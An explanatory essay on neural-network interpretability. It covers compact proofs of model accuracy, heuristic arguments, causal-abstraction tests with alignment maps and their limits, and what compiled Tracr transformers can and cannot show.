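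The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, the attention a number gets rises about 3.4-fold for each step up in size. For the input 10, 49, 3, 50, the 50 therefore gets roughly 77% of the attention, the 49 gets 23%, and the others get almost nothing. The direct path and the order of the numbers barely matter. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000.

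Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 kinds of proof that draw on this account to different degrees. In the table below, k is how many numbers the network reads (4), v is how many values each number can take (64), and d is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each number it reads (32). The operation counts are estimates rounded to a power of two, and the bounds are averages over the 151 networks.

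| Proof | How its cost grows | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹ × k × d | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³ × k² | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | v² × k² + v² × d | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |

Brute force is feasible here only because the task is so small. Four numbers allow 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which Gross says take a minute or so to run. Twenty numbers would allow 64²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶ inputs, and checking them at the same speed would take more than 10²³ years. According to its formula, the computation for the cubic proof grows only with the square of k, the count of input numbers, so going from four to twenty would multiply it by 25.

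The cubic proof uses about two operations for each possible input, far too few to run the network on every one. Gross told Filan that getting this far takes only one insight, which is that the network finds the right answer by attending to a single number. Attention works by averaging, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would do alone. For example, if the network is right on simplified inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 3, 3, 50, 20, it must also be right on 10, 3, 50, 20. The proof therefore has to cover only combinations of a largest number, a final number and one other, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144. Because the order of the numbers barely matters, the researchers also assume the least favourable order each time instead of checking every arrangement, which loses little accuracy.

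To get below the cube of v, the researchers have to avoid going through all these triples, which requires knowing how attention depends on size. A number five smaller than the largest gets only about 1/480 as much attention. They can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and treat each as if it were the most harmful member of the group. Similarly, they work out the direct path's worst effect once instead of separately for every largest number.

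These shortcuts are crude, and alone they lower the bound to 0.349. Knowing which quantities depend on which raises it to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number. For one largest number, the first term is 0 and the second is about 10; for another, the first is 10 and the second is about 0. The sum is always close to 10, but adding the lowest value of each term gives about 0. If we know that the second term hardly depends on anything else, we can add its average for each largest number to the first term and then take the minimum, which is nearly 10.

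Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers would still have to be observed if a proof's assumptions about the network were correct. The brute-force proof makes no assumptions and leaves about 2³⁰ numbers, which is 64 scores for every input. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained.

The tightness of a bound depends on how well the explanation matches the network, as well as on how much detail it includes. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks where this pattern accounts for more of the table.

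### How small unexplained errors ruin a bound

That single pattern fits the attention table very well. Its strength, by the standard measure, is about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next strongest pattern, and the rest looks like noise. But the network stores four smaller tables that must be multiplied together to produce the attention table. To avoid that multiplication, the researchers tried replacing each of the four tables with its own main pattern and calculating an upper limit on the errors this introduced. The limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proven accuracy fell to practically nothing.

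An idealised calculation shows how this happens. It adds up 1,000 terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01, with signs that follow no pattern. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.3 in size. Someone who knows only the size of the terms has to allow for all the signs being the same, which gives 10, about 32 times too large. If the results feed into another sum of the same kind, the overestimate grows to a factor of about 1,000, and after four rounds it is about a million. The real errors stay small throughout, but nobody can prove this without working through the signs.

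This problem complicates the usual practice of leaving noise out of an explanation. An output follows from "the network attends to the largest number and copies it" only if everything else stays small. Strevens's removal rule would keep some statement about the noise, because the derivation fails without it, even though experiments suggest that leaving the noise out is harmless. When Gross and colleagues switched off the part of attention that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

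In the interview with Filan, Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would cover the processes of growth, but it would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. He distinguishes explaining how a network could do a task from explaining how this particular network, with its untidy weights, does it in roughly that way. The second explanation takes up nearly all the length of the proofs.

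An account that leaves out the noise therefore describes an idealised network. Experiments can show that the real network behaves much like the ideal one on the inputs tested, which is enough for many purposes, but they do not rule out an input on which the small errors add up to a large one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, or none that people could follow, why errors do not build up from layer to layer. If they are right, even understanding a network's main method perfectly would not give a short proof that the network follows it.

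### Proofs for other tasks

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to networks that do have rectifier units. The networks added numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the rectifier layer, but had checked the layer itself only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 units approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle.

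Using this account, Yip and colleagues could prove a limit on the error in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights, which is about as few as a check of the weights can take. For the main network they studied, they proved that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the quantity the layer should compute, depending on which of four curves they used. The actual error is 3% to 5%, so the proven limits are 11 to 16 times too high. They attribute the gap to errors that largely cancel, because some rectangles stick out above the curve and others leave gaps below it. They do not know how to prove with little computation that the errors cancel as well as they do.

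Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine shuffles. Shuffling five cards one way and then another gives the same result as some single shuffle, which the network has to name. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks work, one in 2023 and one in 2024. Wu and colleagues turned the 2024 explanation into a proof, but for every network it guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%.

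The researchers' own explanation relies on a symmetry. An idealised network that works as they describe does equally well on every pair, so a single run is enough to check all of them. The rest of the proof puts a bound on how far the real network can depart from the ideal one. The check took 0.75 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers discovered only by looking into the failed proofs that many of these networks did not work in the way they had described.

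Damage tests had been less revealing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the 2024 team's experiments on a network for which that team's explanation could not be right, the results still supported it. They also caution that while a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a useless bound is only weak evidence against one, because whoever turns the informal explanation into a proof may do it clumsily. The 2024 explanation scored 0% even though it contained true observations about the networks.

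### From learned features to proofs

All these proofs took a lot of manual work for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them using a crosscoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations of many layers of a model as combinations of features from one shared list, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers would have to work out how to build a proof from a crosscoder only once, and could then reuse the method on any model that has a crosscoder.

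The procedure treats the crosscoder's version of the activations as the ideal and limits the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from this layer.

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 at every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers, even if those layers add no errors of their own. Layers add new errors partly because features interact. A rectifier responds to the sum of its inputs, so its response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone.

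The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative only within single layers of rectifier units, not for the model as a whole. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the input that an average unit received from features. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 80%, but also increased the error in reproducing the activations by 20%.

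This measures how much a list of features leaves unexplained. In one middle layer, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit. This preserved 10% of the benefit that the full set of features gave the model with an ordinary crosscoder, and 63% with a penalised one. So even a list of features that reproduces the activations well is far from explaining what the model does with them, and most of the explanation may lie in the interactions.

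### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

Worst-case assumptions cause most of the trouble, so one option is to drop them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded Gross's first paper on compact proofs, is working on what it calls heuristic arguments. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument gives a best estimate of a quantity rather than a guaranteed limit. It treats two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, which then changes the estimate.

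Suppose each of two units in a network is active on 10% of inputs, and the network fails only when both are active. A proof based on these facts alone has to allow for the units always being active together, so it can show only that the network fails on at most 10% of inputs. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that the units are independent, which gives an estimate of 10% × 10% = 1%. If we then learn that both units respond to the same word, the estimate goes up. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, because new evidence can undermine a conclusion that was reasonable on the earlier evidence.

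The same presumption gets rid of compounding noise. It puts the sum of 1,000 terms with patternless signs at 0, give or take 0.3, where a proof had to allow for an error of 10 either way. Gross, who says his reading of heuristic arguments is not the Center's own, thinks such arguments could work alongside proofs. Researchers would prove things about the parts of a network they understand, and use estimates or random sampling for the parts that appear to have no structure.

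This seems to describe more realistically how people understand complicated things. An engineer who explains a bridge does not prove that the vibrations of passing cars will never add up in the worst possible way. But the estimate can be wrong if the presumption behind it is false, and a network trained by gradient descent may well contain correlations that nobody has noticed.

An estimate also can't do everything a proof can. Gross's example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks on "print". Proving this would also prove that no attacker can take control of the browser, since an attacker in control could make it print. An estimate that unwanted printing is extremely rare does not support that conclusion, because an attacker would look for the rare case.

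### Short to check and easy to grasp

Measuring an explanation's length by the work needed to check it distinguishes network A from a lookup table or a network of random weights, which the existence guarantee does not. A few lines of algebra prove that network A returns the larger of any two numbers, but checking that a lookup table does so requires reading all 10,000 rows. For a large network of random weights, there is probably no quicker way to find out how often it gives a particular answer than to run it. The measure also answers half of the zip-file objection. Zipping a network does not count as shortening its explanation, because unpacking the file and running the result both take steps.

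*Evaluating Explanations*, which shares an author with the work on shuffles, recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together, which makes the test hard to cheat. The whole network is a perfectly accurate explanation of itself, and "it returns the largest number" is a very simple one, but neither gives a short proof with a good bound.

But the method gives two numbers, a length and a bound, without a rule for weighing one against the other. The cubic proof guarantees 95% accuracy, while the sub-cubic proof guarantees 70% with a sixteenth as many operations, and it isn't clear which reflects the better explanation. The result also depends on the prover's skill with inequalities, so two people who understand a network equally well could end up with very different bounds. Gross agreed with Filan that much of the work on the shuffling networks was fiddly and brought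 little insight, although the same techniques carried over from one task to the next.

The choice of theorem also affects what kind of understanding is measured. A bound on accuracy measures how well someone has explained why a network is usually right, but not whether they have worked out why it makes a particular mistake.

Almost all work on explaining large language models has so far scored similarly low on this measure. Gross told Filan in 2025 that existing interpretability work is "horrible" by the standard of compact proofs, though he thinks it has done decently at finding meaningful structure. He did not expect useful proofs about models as companies deploy them, beyond small savings such as treating two capitalisations of the same word as one case. He thought proofs might be feasible if developers were willing to retrain a model to make it easier to reason about. The crosscoder results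 of 2026 have not changed this overall assessment.

A proof that is quick to check can still be hard to grasp. The record of the sub-cubic proof runs to about two million operations, and nobody will learn anything by reading it. People can grasp the sentence "it attends to the largest number and copies it", together with the argument for why the calculation is valid. Researchers arrived at that sentence by looking at tables of weights, and the proof tested it afterwards. The proof of the four-colour theorem likewise combines an outline that people can follow with a mass of cases checked by machine.

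Filan worried that if a computer searched for the shortest proof by itself, he might read the result and feel no wiser. Gross accepted that this could happen, but thought a very compact proof would at least settle whether there is an explanation to be found. The remaining problem would be translating between "the language of math and the language of your brain", and he was optimistic that people could learn to understand the result. His optimism closely resembles Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand whatever matters in a network. The proofs so far do not test this view, because people supplied the ideas behind them.

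## When a higher-level description is true of a network

Nobody can yet write compact proofs about large models, so researchers usually test a higher-level description by experiment. They write the description as a small algorithm and match each of its variables to a part of the network. Then they make the same change to a variable and to its matching part, and check whether the algorithm and the network still agree.

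### The same outputs or the same steps

The account "start from a and add any excess of b" matches network A's outputs but not the steps it takes to compute them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such an account behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

To compare steps, we have to know what an activation represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation in language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. The unit r(a−b) in network A meets the first condition because we can read the excess of a over b from it. It meets the second because holding it at zero spoils the output. To check the third, we give the unit a value that is false of the current input and see whether the output is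 wrong in the way we would expect.

### Swapping a value between two runs

When we run network A on (7, 2), r(a−b) is 5. We then run it on (3, 5), but replace the value of r(a−b), which would have been 0, with the 5 from the first run. The other two units still compute r(5) = 5 and r(−5) = 0, so the output is 5 + 5 − 0 = 10. The network behaves as if it had received (10, 5), where a does exceed b by 5.

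An account of the network should predict this 10, although it is the wrong answer for (3, 5). The account "excess of a over b, plus b" does so by adding the first run's excess, 5, to the second run's b, also 5. If we map the excess in the rival account, "excess of b over a, plus a", to the same unit, that account adds the first run's excess, 0, to the second run's a, 3, and predicts 3.

In the table, the base is the run we alter and the source is the run that supplies the new value.

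| Base | Source | Output of network A | "Excess of a over b, plus b" | "Excess of b over a, plus a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (7, 2) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| (7, 2) | (3, 5) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| (7, 2) | (9, 5) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| (4, 1) | (6, 3) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The rival gets the last row right only because a − b is 3 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing. In general, if the base is (a, b) and the source is (c, d), the network returns r(c−d) + b and the rival predicts r(d−c) + a. Since r(c−d) − r(d−c) is always c − d, the two agree exactly when c − d equals a − b.

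For whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100 million combinations of a base and a source, and the rival account is right for 666,700 of them, or 0.67%. Researchers call this share the interchange intervention accuracy. The correct account scores 100%. Both accounts score 100% on runs without a swap.

### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought the general form of this test, causal abstraction, to neural networks. They built on definitions that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019. The definition needs a map, usually written τ, that translates a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. It also needs a matching translation ω from changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every permitted change i,

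τ(network run on x with change i) = algorithm run on x with change ω(i).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. For the swap above, the left-hand side means setting r(a−b) to 5 on the input (3, 5), running the rest of the network, and translating the result as "excess 5, output 10". The right-hand side means setting the algorithm's excess to 5 and computing 5 + 5 = 10.

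Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) restate the definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and add the details that matter in practice. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network, and every permitted change to the algorithm must correspond to a change in the network. The strictest form of the definition permits any change. Researchers normally permit only values that arise on some input, perhaps after earlier swaps, so they don't have to consider what network A would do with an excess of −3.

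In network A, each variable has its own unit. In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many units, so researchers apply an alignment map, a one-to-one translation of a layer's activations into new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinates. To swap a variable, researchers translate the activations from both runs into these coordinates, exchange that variable's coordinates, and translate back.

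Geiger and colleagues train the alignment map using a method called distributed alignment search. They first choose an algorithm and a number of coordinates for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The researchers measure the interchange intervention accuracy on swaps not used in training. The map still learns from the answers that the account is supposed to predict. This is harmless if the map can do little by itself, but a powerful map might produce those answers itself.

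### How many accounts can pass

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation of a behaviour. They used networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. The tasks were Boolean functions, which turn zeros and ones into a zero or a one. One example is XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

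Interpretability researchers usually take one of two routes to explaining a network. On the first, they look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then interpret its units as logic gates such as AND and OR. For one small XOR network, this gave 85 circuits with 45,543 valid interpretations, or about 536 per circuit. On the second, they start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that implement it. This gave 159 mappings that passed the causal test.

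Some variety among explanations is unsurprising, because different algorithms can compute XOR. One is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". XOR also has only four possible inputs, so each unit has at most four activations on ordinary runs, too few to rule out many interpretations. But Méloux and colleagues conclude that explanations can be incompatible, differing in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out, even when each one predicts the behaviour and matches the network's states under intervention.

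Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that there is only one ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned structures. The two positions are compatible, because there may be one right account of what a network does even if the available tests cannot distinguish it from its rivals.

Network A shows how this can happen once we add the idle unit r(a+b), whose weight to the output is zero. Take only positive inputs. The excess of b over a, which the rival account needs, can then be read from the hidden units as

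r(a−b) + 2 × r(b) − r(a+b).

On (3, 5) this is 0 + 10 − 8 = 2, and on (7, 2) it is 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, which are the correct values. To give this variable a new value, we leave the other units as they are and adjust r(a−b) until the sum equals that value. If we run the network on (3, 5) but give the variable its value from (7, 2), which is 0, we must set r(a−b) to −2, since −2 + 10 − 8 = 0. The network then returns −2 + 5 − 0 = 3, the output predicted by the rival.

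This works for every swap between positive inputs. If the source's excess of b over a is e, the translation sets r(a−b) to e + a − b, and adding b gives e + a. The rival's score has risen from 0.67% to 100% because of a unit that contributes nothing to the output. The correct account still scores 100% when each variable is mapped to its own units.

The rival's success looks suspect because the translation sets r(a−b) to −2, a value that no rectifier can return, and relies on a unit that the network does not use. Makelov and colleagues described such cases in 2024 as interpretability illusions, in which changing a combination of units alters the behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant. The whole combination meets Harding's conditions, since it carries the right information, fixing it at zero spoils the output, and swapping it causes the predicted errors. Applying the conditions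 to each unit separately exposes the problem, because the network makes no use of r(a+b).

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied to Makelov and colleagues that such illusions may be artefacts of how researchers evaluate the method. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute. They consider a pragmatic standard, which accepts any account that people can use to predict and control the network, and stricter criteria for those who think understanding requires a single explanation. The enlarged network supports the idea that the purpose matters. Either account would do for someone who only wants to steer its output, but someone who wants to know what it does with a and b on an ordinary run needs the first.

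In the original network A, by contrast, no translation can make the rival account true. The hidden activations on (3, 5) and (4, 5) are both 0, 5 and 0. The excess of b over a is 2 and 1 respectively, so under the rival account, swapping the 1 into (3, 5) should give 3 + 1 = 4. But exchanging any parts of two identical states changes nothing, so the network still returns 5. The test can refute an account under every translation when the network has discarded information that the account depends on.

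### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

Sutter and colleagues proved that if a network has discarded nothing and there are no limits on the alignment map, the test can never refute an account that gets the outputs right. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
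3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map, provided the swaps use only values that occur on actual inputs.

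The proof relies on the fact that a single number can encode an entire input. The map gives every variable a coordinate that holds such a code. In an ordinary run, all the codes stand for the same input. After a swap, one coordinate might have the code for (7, 2) while the rest have the code for (3, 5). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map's designer can translate it into any activations. The designer in effect builds the algorithm into the map, by working out what the algorithm would answer and choosing activations from which the network gives that answer. By the third assumption, such activations always exist.

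The second assumption is the most doubtful. Network A breaks it, as (3, 5) and (4, 5) show, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that rectifiers can lose information. But they prove that transformers almost certainly satisfy it before training if the arithmetic is exact, and they found no collisions in the small networks they tested. The third assumption may fail for language models with very large vocabularies, because some tokens might never receive the highest score, although this seems to be rare.

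The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect knowledge of both the network and its inputs. Experiments must determine whether ordinary training finds maps that are too powerful.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

In the first experiments, a three-layer network received two pairs of short lists of numbers. It had to output "true" if the lists were equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they were equal in only one. One candidate algorithm checks each pair for equality, then compares the results. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of alignment map: one that assigns whole units to variables, one that rotates the space of activations, and a flexible non-linear map that is itself a neural network.

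With rotations, the match became much worse in the third layer, as earlier researchers had also found. This pattern seems to show where the network stores the two equalities. But with the non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

The second task was closer to what language models do. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses that order to pick the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

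Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It matched the two smallest models less well after training, perhaps because training had made the relevant information harder for the map to extract. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. With rotations, the match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

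The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained models. The results for those models are a separate finding, and in one respect a more worrying one. A model with random weights passes on a scrambled copy of the text without computing who received the mango. A map with enough layers can learn to unscramble that copy and produce activations that lead to the right name.

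Finding a higher-level description that matches a network can be as uninformative as deriving its output from the low-level description. We can trace the computation of any network, even one with random weights. If we allow any map between the network and an algorithm, a match with a simple algorithm is almost as easy to find, so a match alone doesn't show that the network does anything simple. A score of 100% is therefore informative only if the map could have scored badly.

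### Restricting the map

The strictest remedy is to map each variable directly to its own set of units, without a translation, as we did for network A. The map then cannot compute anything itself. But a single unit in a large model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so this restriction would rule out many true accounts as well as false ones. It also gave the lowest scores in most of the experiments on equality.

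Most researchers therefore allow linear maps, usually rotations. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode each piece of information in a linear subspace, roughly a set of directions in the space of activations. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They also cite studies in which recurrent networks, an older kind that reads a sequence step by step, use representations that no linear map captures. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn point out that the circle need not count against the hypothesis, because a linear feature may have more than one dimension.

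Rotations are also less strict than they seem, because a false account can pass or fail depending on a choice of scale that makes no difference to what the network does. In the enlarged network A, no rotation makes the rival account pass. But one does if we divide the weight into r(−b) by four and multiply the weight from it to the output by four, which leaves every output unchanged. One axis of this rotation points in the direction (1, 2, −1, −1), with the units in the order r(a−b), r(b), the rescaled r(−b) and r(a+b). On (3, 5), the activations are 0, 5, 0 and 8. Swapping in the excess of 0 from (7, 2) moves them along that axis to −2/7, 31/7, 2/7 and 58/7. The output is then −2/7 + 31/7 − 4 × 2/7 = 3, as the rival predicts.

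Another approach is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the property by itself. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe with the shortest description. They never agreed on a solution, and Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty with alignment maps. Without an agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity, nobody can say whether a simple map that scores 90% supports an account better than a complicated one that scores 100%. Compact proofs have the same problem, since a proof's length must be weighed against the tightness of its bound.

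A more promising requirement is that the map should work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. If the map identified where the model represents the order of the names, its accuracy should not depend on which names are used. But the requirement has to specify what counts as new, because in the main experiments the maps worked on sentences outside their training data, even for untrained models.

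Researchers can also use untrained models as a control, by training the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights and crediting an account only for how much better it scores on the trained network. The eight-layer map would get no credit on the task with the names, since it scored about 100% on both networks. The rotations would get some, because their score rose with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe the linear hypothesis in this case, but that they cannot justify the inference formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

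Each of these restrictions is a hypothesis about how the network stores information, and researchers need evidence for it as well as for the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about sparse autoencoders. Using one means assuming that features are linear and that only a few are active at a time, even though the method may seem to rely on the data alone. They think every method needs some assumption about structure, because there is no general way to separate mixed-up concepts without one. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is good reason to think a feature is linear, and otherwise accepting the trade-off.

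### A detailed neuron reduced to a short rule

A tightly restricted description worked in one case from neuroscience. A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of signals per second from other cells, through contacts spread over its branches, and at each moment it either fires or stays silent. Researchers had built simulations of such neurons with thousands of parameters for their shape and the electrical properties of their membranes. The simulations reproduced real recordings well, but it was hard to tell from them what made a neuron fire.

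The researchers narrowed the question to one condition, the response to a touch on a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They sorted the incoming signals by how recently each had arrived, how far from the cell body, and whether it encouraged or discouraged firing. They then looked for the weights for these groups that best predicted the neuron's behaviour. They also found that they had to allow for the neuron's own recent activity, because a neuron that has just fired is less likely to fire again at once. The result was a short rule:

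chance of firing = f(weighted sum of the signals − penalty for having just fired),

where f is a fixed curve that turns the total into a probability. With invented weights, suppose that a recent signal near the cell body counts as 1, one from further away as 0.4, and a discouraging one as −1.2. Twenty near signals, ten distant ones and eight discouraging ones then add up to 20 + 4 − 9.6 = 14.4. If the neuron has just fired and the penalty is 5, the total drops to 9.4.

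The rule predicted the detailed model's firing with 97% accuracy. It also held for seven model neurons with different shapes and membranes, although the best weights differed slightly. Unlike an eight-layer alignment map, a weighted sum with a penalty can't do much computing of its own, so the rule could easily have failed, which makes its success informative.

Whether the 97% is impressive depends on how often the neuron fires. If it were silent in 97% of the moments tested, always predicting silence would also be right 97% of the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that a level of precision means little without a stated way to measure it.

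The figure also concerns outputs, so it is evidence of behavioural faithfulness. To test whether the weighted sum is a real intermediate step, researchers could give the detailed model two very different sets of signals with the same sum and the same recent firing, and check whether the chance of firing is also the same. The rule covers only the condition the researchers built it for. When a rat moves its whiskers by itself, predicting the same neurons' firing requires additional features.

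## How learned networks differ from designed systems

The researchers who reduced the detailed neuron to a short rule had to work out which variables mattered. An engineer reading a lift's control program has an easier job, because its programmers chose the variables, named them and documented what each one is for. The program and a trained network both have a complete low-level description, but only the program also comes with a shorter one that people can use.

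### What a designer leaves behind

Suppose a programmer writes a program that returns the larger of two numbers. She starts from a specification, which defines the right answer for every input. She divides the work into modules and gives each a function, such as reading the numbers or comparing them. She writes a few lines of source code, which another program, the compiler, translates into machine code, the long list of elementary instructions that a chip carries out.

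Machine code is about as hard to read as a list of weights, but hardly anyone needs to read it. A correct compiler guarantees that the machine code gives the results the source code specifies. It can also save a table that links each stretch of machine code to the line it came from, and each variable to its place in memory. The table has gaps when the compiler rearranges steps to make the program run faster, but programmers rely on it every day. In the terms of causal abstraction, the source code gives programmers the algorithm and the table gives them the map τ. People who study a trained network have to find both, and the experiments on untrained models showed how easily they can find a meaningless match.

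A designed program can fail to do what its designer wanted. If a program is meant to return the larger of two numbers but the programmer types "<" instead of ">", it returns the smaller one, and the compiled machine code has the same mistake. But we can tell it is a mistake because the program doesn't meet its specification, and we can find it in the source code. Training also has a specification of sorts, the measure of error, but this covers only the network's outputs, not what any unit should do.

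Network A is a designed system. Its designer chose its nine weights so that r(a−b) holds the excess of a over b, which is why a one-sentence account was available from the start. Training might produce the same weights, network B's weights, or something messier, but it would not produce a description of what the units do.

### Transformers compiled from readable programs

A transformer can be compiled from source code. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues proposed in 2021 for reasoning about transformers. RASP has two main kinds of instruction. Tracr turns instructions that compute something for each token separately into layers of hidden units, and instructions that select certain tokens and average a value over them into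 attention heads.

One of the example programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the text "xacx", it first marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

To compile a program, Tracr draws a graph of its operations and works out which values each variable can take. It builds each operation from a library of hand-made blocks of weights and assigns the blocks to layers. It also gives each variable its own directions in the list of numbers that all the layers read from and write to. The compiled x-counting model keeps 14 numbers for each token. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, and anyone can look up what each number means.

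Compiled transformers are therefore a useful control case. A method that can't recover the program from a compiled transformer deserves little trust when researchers apply it to a trained one. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without such cases to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used compiled transformers from Tracr to test a method for finding circuits automatically.

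Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to translate compiled weights back into RASP. The model reproduced the source program exactly in more than 30% of the test cases, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. Thurnherr and Riesen count every equivalent program as a valid decompilation, which is generous because networks A and B are also functionally equivalent. Still, the exact reproductions show that compiled weights preserve the program in a form that a trained model can recover.

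### What gradient descent did to a compiled program

Tracr's models waste space because every variable has its own reserved directions, so Lindner and colleagues tried to compress the models. They inserted a single matrix that squeezes the shared list of numbers into a shorter one, and trained only this matrix by gradient descent. The training penalised any difference from the compiled model in the final output and in the output of each layer.

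The x-counting model needed only 6 numbers per token to do its task as well as it did with 14. A version with 8 numbers mostly kept separate directions for the variables that matter. It dropped the inputs for other letters and packed the token positions into overlapping directions. Researchers call this packing superposition and think it lets trained networks represent far more features than they have dimensions.

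A program for sorting numbers gave a more troubling result. It finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many of the others are smaller, then moves the number there. The compiled model stores the place as a list with one entry for each possible place, where the correct entry is 1 and the rest are 0. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The compressed model seems to store the place as a single number instead. The source code no longer describes that step correctly, even though the training had penalised this kind of departure.

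Ordinary training has no source code to depart from, so the gap can only be wider. But a learned network can still be readable. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes an intermediate case, the "Transformer Programs" of Friedman and colleagues, which learn by gradient descent under constraints strict enough that researchers can turn the resulting transformer back into a readable program. Other researchers start from compiled models and make them more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a collection of 86 programs with transformers trained so that changing a value has the same effects in the realistic model as in the original.

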